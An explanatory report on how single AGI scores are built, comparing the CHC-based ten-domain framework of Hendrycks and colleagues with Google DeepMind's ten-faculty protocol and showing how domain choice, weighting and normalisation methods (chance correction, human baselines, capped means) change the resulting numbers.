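# Single scores for artificial general intelligence: how the choice of domains, weights and efficiency measures decides the number

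## What a single AGI score is and how the best-known one is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what would count as AGI. An AGI score is an attempt to settle the question with one number, usually from 0 to 100%, meant to show how close a system is to AGI. An evaluator tests the system on several kinds of ability, converts the results to a common scale and combines them, as a school combines marks in different subjects into a grade average. Statisticians call this kind of number a composite score.

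### Why people want one number

Claims made in September 2026, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, show why people want a single AGI score. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

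The society, a research body, also gathered Astra's published results. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results don't show whether the FrontierMath score makes up for the AutomationBench score, or how high any of the scores would have to be for AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers who objected that the record scores owed more to heavy prompt optimisation than to general intelligence.

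With a score whose method is published, people would still have such disputes, but they could argue about a particular step. They could also compare two systems, or one company's systems two years apart, on the same terms.

### Five choices behind any such number

Building a composite score means choosing domains, a scale, weights, a rule of combination and a threshold. Domains are the broad abilities that go into the score, such as mathematics or visual processing, and a system's profile is the list of its separate domain results. Normalisation converts measurements to a common scale by fixing what counts as zero and full marks on each, so that a reaction time in milliseconds and a percentage of correct answers can be added together. A weight is the share of the total that a domain can contribute.

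The rule of combination turns the profile into one figure. Most often it is plain addition:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a domain result, each w is that domain's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Because the weighted results are added, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another (compensation). The threshold is the score at which the builder is prepared to call a system AGI.

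An imaginary system with 100% in language and 20% in memory scores 60% overall if the two domains have equal weight. If language counts three times as much as memory, it scores 80%. If the builder reports the lowest domain result instead of an average, it scores 20%. A system with 50% in both domains scores 50% under all three methods. The more uneven the domain results, the more the builder's choices can change the overall score.

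### The theory of human abilities underneath

The best-known AGI score comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025). Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the 33 authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. *A Definition of AGI* adapts its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists use to design intelligence tests.

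CHC theory is based on factor analysis. Researchers give many different tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and treat each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Drawing on more than a century of such studies, the theory arranges abilities in three levels, or strata, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom, including induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and report that by the 2000s almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests had moved towards it. They refer readers to other scholars for its limitations. One of their co-authors, Kevin McGrew, is also one of the theory's main developers, so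 their assessment is not fully independent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory, describes it as a model that researchers continually reorganise.

The theory gives an AGI score a list of abilities that nobody compiled with a particular AI system in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework for this because its proponents cannot rewrite the domain structure to suit themselves. But the audit also finds that the builder still decides how to adapt human tests to machines, what weights to use and how to combine the results. The LAPITHS paper, for example, starts from the same list but keeps five domains where Hendrycks and colleagues have ten, and marks each of the five 0, 0.5 or 1.

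### Ten domains of ten points

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. The comparison is with one individual, so a system need not match the combined knowledge of every specialist. The definition does not consider economic value, and the authors do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. They add that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

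The ten domains carry ten points each. Most correspond to one broad ability in CHC theory, but general knowledge covers two and speed draws on three. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which builds on the framework, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains. They say they did this to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

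Each domain's ten points are split among narrower tests. The table shows the split and the percentage of each domain's points earned by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The original paper instead gives points out of 100 for the whole test, so GPT-5's four points out of ten for vision appear as 4% there and 40% here.

| Domain | How its ten points divide | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
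| General knowledge | common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0% | 70% |
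| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, links between them 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0% | 60% |
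| Speed | ten tests of 1 point each, from reading speed to reaction time | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | 100 points | **27%** | **57%** |

The three memory domains are easy to confuse. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and change it, for instance by reversing a list of numbers. Storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it days later. Retrieval is the ability to access what a system already knows, which includes producing ideas or words quickly and not inventing facts.

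### How a system earns its points

The rules for awarding points differ from test to test. In science, a system gets one point for the top mark on a US Advanced Placement examination in physics, chemistry or biology (physics requires two papers) and another for the top mark in a second subject. A third subject adds nothing, because the test is meant to establish appreciable knowledge of science, not mastery of all of it. In common sense, a system gets both points or none. It must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements, with internet search switched off.

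The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern and completes it. It draws on two private sets of these puzzles and compares the system's result with those of a human population. A result below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns one point, and anything higher earns two. The evaluator gives the puzzles once as verbal descriptions and once as pictures, so the maximum is four points. GPT-5 scored two.

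Other tests are stricter, awarding either all their points or none. A system gets the four points for avoiding hallucinations only if its rate of invented answers is below 5% on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Neither model met this condition. For the two visual reasoning points, the paper requires 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as mental rotation, chart reading and telling the time from a clock face. A system that scored 79% on one benchmark and 95% on the other four would get no points, the same as a system that cannot process images.

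To test long-term storage, the evaluator presents material such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a set of invented people with their hobbies. The evaluator asks about it later, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experience, and in a fresh session so that the model can't reread the earlier conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the whole domain. The speed tests compare the system with the average well-educated adult, and time that a model spends "thinking" before a simple answer counts against it.

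So the standard of a well-educated adult varies somewhat by ability. It is set at the average for reaction time but at the 90th percentile for full marks in induction. Once a system has all ten points in a domain, further progress there doesn't raise its score.

The last step is to add up the points, which for GPT-5 gives 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a different way to combine the domain scores, describes this score as an arithmetic mean. Because the domains have equal weight, the result is the same, and the ten percentages in the GPT-5 column average 57%.

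GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning accounts for seven of those points, mathematics six, hearing six, vision four, reading and writing four, working memory two and general knowledge one. Scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, the framework's co-author Adam Khoja attributes the gain mainly to image support, audio support, a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics. His list omits reasoning, the largest gain. Ten of the 30 points come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, so a third of the rise reflects new kinds of input and output rather than better performance at what GPT-4 already did.

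### Why some papers say 58%

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, and that figure is still in circulation, including in the coherence paper. In that version's summary table, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 five points for working memory, but the points in their detailed table add up to four: two for text, none for sound, one for images and video, and one for links between them. The current version has four in both tables and a total of 57%. Since the detailed grades didn't change, this looks like a correction of a copying or addition error. Recalculating the score from a later paper requires checking whether that paper puts working memory at 50% or 40%.

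### Graders and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI through a long list of task descriptions with examples. Anyone can grade a system against the list by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They write that the definition is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". Companies sometimes train their models on material close to a well-known test, and even without such training, a model can do well on a fixed set of questions but lack the ability they are meant to test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore usually treat passing a named benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for the points, and they advise graders to rephrase questions or swap in similar ones.

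The drawback is that the result depends on who does the grading. A synthetic voice earns two points if it sounds natural and not robotic, and one more if it can hold a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. Image and video generation is worth three points on similarly loose criteria. Two graders who disagreed completely about those tests alone would end up six points apart. The authors accept that "different people could issue their own estimates of the AGI score" and say readers can judge whether a given grader was reasonable, but they publish their own figures without a range. The audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

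The paper calls its weights "one of many possible configurations" and gives each domain an equal share to favour breadth. Weights within domains are unequal, and the single condition on hallucinations counts as much as planning, adaptation, rhythm and musical judgement combined. Because a high total can conceal a complete lack of long-term memory, the paper recommends publishing the profile with the score.

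### Two old models

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are old models, and their profiles do not show what AI can do at the end of 2026. The profiles are still used because there is little to replace them. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on their project site. The November 2026 coevolution paper still takes its figures for a frontier model from the same source.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed how a later system, GPT-5.4, would score, but did not measure it. He expected it to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, once it had the software to work as an agent. He highly doubted that it would reach 100%, and suspected that even 100% would fall short of AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

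The results for GPT-6 Astra give some idea of how outdated the old profile is. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that test to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra might well earn the adaptation point in a new grading, but it could not score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics, however well it did on FrontierMath, because GPT-5 already had all ten points.

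## Choosing the domains

The choice of domains affects a score before any testing begins. GPT-5 earned ten points for mathematics because Hendrycks and colleagues had made mathematics one of their ten domains. Without that domain, the model would lose one of its two perfect results. People who design such scores can take domains from a theory of human abilities, cognitive science more broadly, paid work or existing benchmarks.

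### Where a list can come from

CHC theory has a large stock of tests that psychologists have spent decades designing to isolate one ability at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted that precision because a system can sometimes complete a broad task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a chatbot with no memory of last week's conversation can still answer questions about it if someone pastes in the transcript.

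Cognitive science draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models as well as test scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, used this research to compile a list of ten faculties for Google DeepMind. Such a list can make attention, for example, a faculty of its own, whereas CHC theory spreads it across several other abilities. But the researchers have to use their own judgment, rather than a statistical analysis, to decide where one faculty ends and the next begins.

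A list of paid tasks would tie the score to something employers and governments already care about. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, describes how the goal narrowed. AGI once meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Most researchers later limited it to tasks at a computer, and more recently some limited it further to most of the "economically valuable" ones.

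Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of AGI because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Burnell and colleagues see a use for both trials on real work and cognitive tests. The trials help people decide whether to deploy a system and predict its economic effects, while the cognitive tests help explain why it fails. They acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how much a weakness in each cognitive faculty matters in practice.

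Existing benchmarks take the least work to use, since developers have already published results for many models. David Rein of Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told Science News that such results allow reasonable comparisons between models but reveal little about real-world performance. A score built from existing benchmarks also reflects what interested the people who wrote them. Burnell and colleagues found useful tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

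It can also be unclear which domain a benchmark belongs to. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggested to Science News that ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning, might only test image recognition. His reason was that older language models did well on similar puzzles when given the grids as text. He also complained that many developers publish a single accuracy figure for each benchmark. Without a breakdown by question type, nobody can sort the results into separate abilities.

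### How many abilities CHC theory contains

Choosing CHC theory does not settle how many domains a score should have. Kevin McGrew, the CHC theorist who co-wrote the AGI framework, recommends the plural "CHC theories". In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), he explains that the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll never formally agreed on one theory. A test author arranged the joint name in 1999 for practical reasons, and Horn and Carroll continued to disagree about whether general intelligence exists as an ability.

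Versions of the theory differ in how many broad abilities they list. Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, count about eight. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces an earlier list of 16 by McGrew. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, which concerns federal judges, describes a version with 17, three of them unconfirmed, and reports that leading experts think the research may support as many as 20.

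Niileksela and colleagues treat reading, writing and mathematics as academic skills, which people typically learn through direct instruction, rather than as cognitive abilities. The shortest version of the domain list would keep only the eight domains that match theirs. With equal weights, GPT-5 would score 46% and GPT-4 21%. GPT-5 loses 11 points because this version leaves out the two domains in which it had full marks. McGrew's own analysis supports Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to include them, since it finds separate factors for mathematics and for reading and writing, but someone who left them out could also cite CHC research.

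Four of the 16 abilities have no counterpart in the AGI framework: smell, touch, the sense of the body's position and movement, and the control of physical movements. The coevolution paper's count of six omissions probably also includes specialised knowledge and speed of movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues partly cover under general knowledge and speed.

Critics have also called CHC theory circular. Test designers used it to organise the Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used set of intelligence tests, and researchers then used data from those tests to confirm the theory. McGrew, who worked on the tests, accepts that the criticism was fair in the early years but thinks it no longer matters because many other researchers now use and test the theory. He cites an analysis of data from more than 3,900 people and six sets of intelligence tests that supported the theory's classification of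 65 of 66 tests.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues regard eight faculties as the building blocks of human thought: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing outputs such as speech, text or movements. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and correct it. Executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses, keep behaviour directed at a goal. They add two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

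Both lists have ten entries, but they divide up the mind differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | a domain | part of memory |
| School mathematics | a domain | parts of reasoning and problem solving |
| Reading and writing | a domain | parts of perception and generation |
| Memory | three domains: working memory, storage and retrieval | one faculty, with working memory under executive functions |
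| Learning | mostly within long-term storage | a faculty |
| Attention | no domain, but part of the definitions of reasoning and working memory | a faculty |
| Metacognition | no domain; the closest test is avoiding hallucinations (4 points) | a faculty |
| Social cognition | no domain; theory of mind has 2 points | a faculty |
| Planning | 1 point within reasoning | part of executive functions |
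| Speed | a domain | measured separately from the ten faculties |
| Physical movement | left out | part of generation |

School subjects account for much of the difference. General knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing make up 30 of the 100 points in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. DeepMind's researchers set no weights, but if each of their faculties counted for 10%, divided equally among its main parts, world knowledge would count for 2%, as one of five parts of memory. Mathematics would count for 4%, because it is one of five parts of both reasoning and problem solving. GPT-5's perfect mathematics result would then be worth less than half what it is worth in the Hendrycks framework.

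DeepMind's list gives far more space to knowing one's own limits than the CHC-based framework does. Its metacognition domain includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors, recalling where something was learned and choosing a suitable way to study. A model that gives a wrong answer but warns that it is unsure does better at estimating its accuracy than one that gives the same answer with complete confidence. The CHC-based framework measures the rate of invented answers, which captures only part of metacognition.

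CHC research itself offers some support for including more tests of attention. In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied how scores on different tests relate to one another in people aged 9 to 19. Three of the four most central tests measured speed, working memory or fluent retrieval. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for further study, that control of attention may explain this.

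DeepMind's researchers include in social cognition reading facial expressions and tone of voice, understanding other people's beliefs, cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving. They note that persuasion and deception could count as harmful capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social abilities across several domains: empathy falls under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under image captioning, and theory of mind under reasoning. CHC theory may change on this point, since the revisions McGrew describes add a broad ability for emotional intelligence.

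Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list because people disagree about what makes new work good. They expect other tests to measure some of the abilities behind creativity, such as producing many different ideas.

### DeepMind's three-stage protocol

In the first stage of the protocol, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible, remain private so that developers cannot train on them, and vary in difficulty and format. An independent third party should check the tasks and the results.

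In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. This group is broader than the well-educated adults with whom Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI.

In the third stage, evaluators combine results from several tasks to work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. Simple aggregation is the easiest way to do this, but Burnell and colleagues think item response theory could give more robust results. This method estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers and the difficulty of each question. They also want evaluators to report how uncertain each estimate is, since a task may fail to isolate its faculty and an AI system may give very different answers when repeating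 the same task.

The protocol ends with ten results and no overall score. Burnell and colleagues describe some patterns the results could form. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses, however strong it is elsewhere. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that.

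Burnell and colleagues describe the middle pattern as matching at least half of the human sample, but few people would meet that standard on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would score above the median on every one (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The real proportion would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it would still be below half.

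DeepMind's researchers prefer to test a complete system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and developers often do not disclose how the parts work. The result then depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, as when a system can search the internet during a history quiz meant to measure its memory. Burnell and colleagues would decide test by test whether to allow tools, but insist that human participants should have the same ones.

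The profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems, so there is no figure to compare with GPT-5's 57%. Many of the necessary tests did not exist when DeepMind published the framework. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon to build these tests on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions.

### How splitting and merging change the score

When all domains have equal weight, dividing an ability into more domains increases its share of the score. Two of the ten domains in the CHC-based framework are long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval, so long-term memory makes up 20% of the score. Combining them would leave nine domains and reduce that share to 11%.

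GPT-5 scored 0% in storage and 40% in retrieval, so merging the two domains would give it 20% in the combined domain and raise its average from 57% to 61% across the remaining nine. GPT-4 has the same two memory results, but its average would rise by less than one point, from 27% to a rounded 28%. Merging the domains would therefore widen the gap between the models from 30 points to 33 without any change in their performance.

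The effect of merging two equally weighted domains follows a simple formula:

change in score = (M − m) / (n − 1)

Here M is the old overall score, m is the average of the two merged domains and n is the old number of domains. For GPT-5's memory, this gives (57 − 20) / 9, or about 4 points. Merging two domains raises the score if they are weak and lowers it if they are strong. Combining mathematics with reading and writing, two domains where GPT-5 has 100%, would lower its overall score to 52%.

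Merging vision and hearing would change GPT-5's total only slightly, to 58%, because its average across the two is 50%, close to its overall score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* goes further and puts vision, smell, touch and movement into one of its five domains. The paper calls this an "ad hoc supercategory", so only the parts, not the grouping, come from CHC theory.

Splitting a domain has the opposite effect. McGrew's list of 16 abilities includes three for speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as one. If speed became three domains and GPT-5 scored 30% in each, its total would fall to 52.5%.

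### Whether long-term memory should count twice

Earlier versions of CHC theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), a critique of the AGI framework, relies on one of those versions. Reynolds's own proposal still separates storage from retrieval, because some systems may be able to record information but not find it again. He says this division comes from ideas about how memory works, not from CHC theory's factor structure.

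More recent research gives the division some statistical support. McGrew lists it among the proposed revisions to the theory, and Niileksela and colleagues already count two abilities, learning efficiency (taking in new information) and retrieval fluency (producing words or ideas from memory). *Evidence of Validity for a Newly Developed Digital Cognitive Test Battery* uses the same pair, following studies that found a separate factor for fluency.

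The evidence is better for retrieval fluency than for learning efficiency. In the network analysis by McGrew and colleagues, the fluency tests formed their own group. The researchers left two tests of learning efficiency out of the main analysis, and when they added them as a check, the overall pattern became less clear. They concluded that learning efficiency needs further study with other tests. Niileksela and colleagues listed two abilities but combined them into a single score in their own analysis.

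Even if the division is right for people, it does not fully match the AGI framework. The framework gives six of its ten retrieval points for fluency and four for avoiding hallucinations, which the fluency tests in the network analysis did not measure. And separate factors show only that people who do well on one group of tests do not always do equally well on the other. Whoever builds a score still has to decide whether each group should count as much as all of mathematics.

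### Overlapping domains

A domain can also gain extra weight when other domains depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their ten domains are "deeply interdependent". Advanced mathematics requires reasoning, recognising an image requires general knowledge, and understanding a film requires vision, hearing and working memory together. A system with poor vision can therefore lose points in several domains.

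At least 28 of the 100 points require images or sound. Vision and hearing are worth ten points each, and eight of the ten working memory points involve sounds, images, video or links between them. GPT-4 earned none of these points, and GPT-5 earned 12. The table shows the effect of leaving out the 28 points.

| | All 100 points | The other 72 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 37.5% (27 of 72) |
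| GPT-5 | 57% | 62.5% (45 of 72) |
| Gap | 30 points | 25 points |

The true number is higher than 28, because one version of the induction puzzles uses pictures, the storage tests include remembering films and designs, and several speed tests involve images or sounds. A grader would have to check each test to find the exact total.

Whether this is too much depends on whether a general intelligence has to see and hear. Burnell and colleagues think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each additional one is likely to help. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, but a model without image or audio input cannot score above 72% on their test, however well it reasons.

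Improvements can also appear in an unexpected domain. GPT-5 could handle much longer documents than GPT-4, but both received full marks for working memory with text. Hendrycks and colleagues counted this improvement under reading instead.

Some domains on DeepMind's list overlap by design. Problem solving relies heavily on planning and reasoning, so a weakness in reasoning would probably lower the results for both reasoning and problem solving. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving because they want to know how well a system can use its faculties together. That is useful in a profile, but averaging the ten results would count some of the same weaknesses twice.

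### Whether a list made for people fits machines

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out physical skills, uses English examples, is not culturally neutral, and tests knowledge of only a selection of subjects. English usage is worth three points, and the sample questions include who the president of the United States is and what the US Civil Rights Movement wanted to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that future researchers adapt the tests to other languages and cultures.

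*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more basic objection that translation would not answer. Research on people cannot establish whether a test measures the same ability in a machine. A person who repeats a list of numbers has to hold it in mind, whereas a language model still has the list in its input. If both get full marks, they may still not have shown the same ability. The paper also asks whether results are comparable between AI systems that differ in design, memory, tools and prompting.

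The boundaries between domains may not transfer to machines either, because they come from factor analysis of people's results. According to McGrew, Carroll was much more cautious about inferring one underlying process from a shared factor than different processes from separate factors. Machines may have quite different strengths and weaknesses from people. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term storage, though whether AI test scores share a general factor is a separate statistical question. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes CHC theory and language models as incompatible in its subtitle.

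DeepMind's researchers accept that this objection partly applies to human-based lists, including their own. They expect that some human abilities will turn out not to matter for AI, and that AI will have abilities missing from their list. Some systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception and require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

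The two frameworks differ most in practice on memory. Burnell and colleagues regard the division between short-term and long-term memory as a feature of the human brain that may not apply to AI. They would test how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the division, and regard very long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. They argue that long inputs are expensive and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. An AI agent that saves notes and rereads them days later might therefore do well on Burnell and colleagues' memory tests but get no points for memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues.

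Hendrycks and colleagues defend basing their list on humans by writing that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is a good reason to use people as the standard for how broad a system's abilities should be, but a weaker argument for their particular ten domains, because DeepMind's researchers also started from people and arrived at a different ten.

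## Putting different tests on one scale

Before adding up the results of different tests, an evaluator has to decide which result on each test counts as 0, which counts as 100, and how to score the results in between.

Most methods use the same formula and differ in the two end points:

scaled score = 100 × (result − zero point) / (top point − zero point)

Suppose a system scores 60% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Random guessing gives 25%, the average person gets 80%, one person in ten scores below 60%, and the best available model gets 90%. The table shows the system's score under five common methods.

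| Method | Zero | 100 | Calculation | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | no right answers | all answers right | 60 / 100 | 60 |
| Chance to perfect | random guessing | all answers right | (60 − 25) / (100 − 25) | 47 |
| Human baseline | random guessing | the average person | (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) | 64 |
| Percentile | below everyone in the sample | above everyone in the sample | share of people who score lower | 10 |
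| Best model | no right answers | the best model's result | 60 / 90 | 67 |

Fixing the two ends of a scale does not make the steps between them equal. A rise from 50% to 55% correct adds as much to an average as a rise from 90% to 95%, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. The last few questions may also be much harder than the rest.

### Correcting for guesses

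Percent correct is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on who else takes the test. Its weakness is that a system that guesses gets about 50% on a test with two options and close to zero on a test with written answers. The usual correction is

scaled score = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the system's accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted this correction for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* shows how the correction can change a ranking. Model A gets 0% on a test with written answers and 52% on a two-option test, while model B gets 10% and 40%. A leads on raw averages, 26% to 25%, because of its higher score on the two-option test, where both models did about as well as a coin toss. The correction changes A's scores to 0% and 4%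 and B's to 10% and 0%, so B leads on average, 5% to 2%.

Hugging Face points out that the correction for guessing acts like a change in weights. On a two-option test, only 50 raw points separate guessing from a perfect score, so each raw point above chance adds two scaled points. With four options it adds 1.33, and with written answers it adds one. Even if an evaluator gives every test the same official weight, the correction therefore affects how much a correct answer on each test counts toward the combined score.

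Evaluators also have to decide what to do with results below chance. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets them to zero. This slightly raises the average for a system that guesses, because its below-chance results no longer offset its above-chance ones. A system that gets 52% on one two-option test and 48% on another would have a normalized average of 2 instead of 0. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, keeps the negative values. It deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer to a four-option question, so random guessing scores zero on average.

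Some strategies that need no ability score higher than random guessing, so random guessing is not always the right zero point. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) instead sets zero at the best score a model could get by always giving the same answer. One of its tasks is to judge whether at least half the digits in a random string of zeros and ones are ones. Ties count as yes, so for strings of eight digits a model that always answers yes is right about 64% of the time. If zero were set at 50%, the score for random guessing, that model would get more than a quarter of full marks.

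Trying several prompts and reporting the best result can also raise a score by luck. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes comparing that result with the best score from the same number of random guessers. On a two-option test with 100 questions, the best of ten guessers would score about 58% on average.

Even with a good correction, some tests can count more than others. CORE, a composite benchmark described in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), averages chance-corrected results from 21 groups of tasks, but the average has 22 entries because one test, HellaSwag, appears in two versions and so counts twice.

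### Measuring against a person

A human baseline gives the top of the scale a meaning that people care about. It also works for tests with no perfect score, such as video games, and for the number of moves in a puzzle, as in ARC-AGI-3.

Researchers who trained AI systems on Atari games worked through many of these problems in the 2010s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a large set of these games for testing AI, tried dividing each system's score by that of a random player. In Freeway the random player scored close to zero, so ordinary results turned into thousands. In Asteroids no learning system got above 1. Later researchers settled on a formula that subtracts the random player's score and uses a human score as the top:

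human-normalised score = (system − random) / (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the fixed reference scores from that period. The professional human player beat the random player by 12 points in Boxing and by about 69,500 points in Private Eye, and both margins count equally on the common scale.

The result then depends on how well the human played. *The Arcade Learning Environment* warned that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game. In Skiing, the human reference was so close to the best possible score that perfect play would score only 108%, while the AI agent C51 scored 5,199% in Atlantis.

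Such extreme results made the mean and the median rank methods differently. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced C51, reported that a method called prioritised replay had a higher mean than the duelling architecture (434% against 373%) but a lower median (124% against 151%). The paper also corrected C51's mean from 1,010% to 701%, because games of Atlantis had run longer than the standard 30 minutes. That one game out of 57 accounted for the whole difference, and the median stayed at 178%.

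The median has the opposite fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that a system could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median.

### The cap at human level

One solution is to cap each score at the human level. *Agent57* (2020) limits each result to between 0% and 100% before averaging. Of the six agents it compares, MuZero had the highest mean (5,662%) and the highest median, but the lowest capped mean (90%). MuZero scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and no better than a random player on Venture. The agent Agent57 had a lower mean, 4,766%, but its capped mean was 100% because it beat the human reference in all 57 games. The paper treats the capped mean as the better measure of general performance because it emphasizes games where an agent is still worse than a person.

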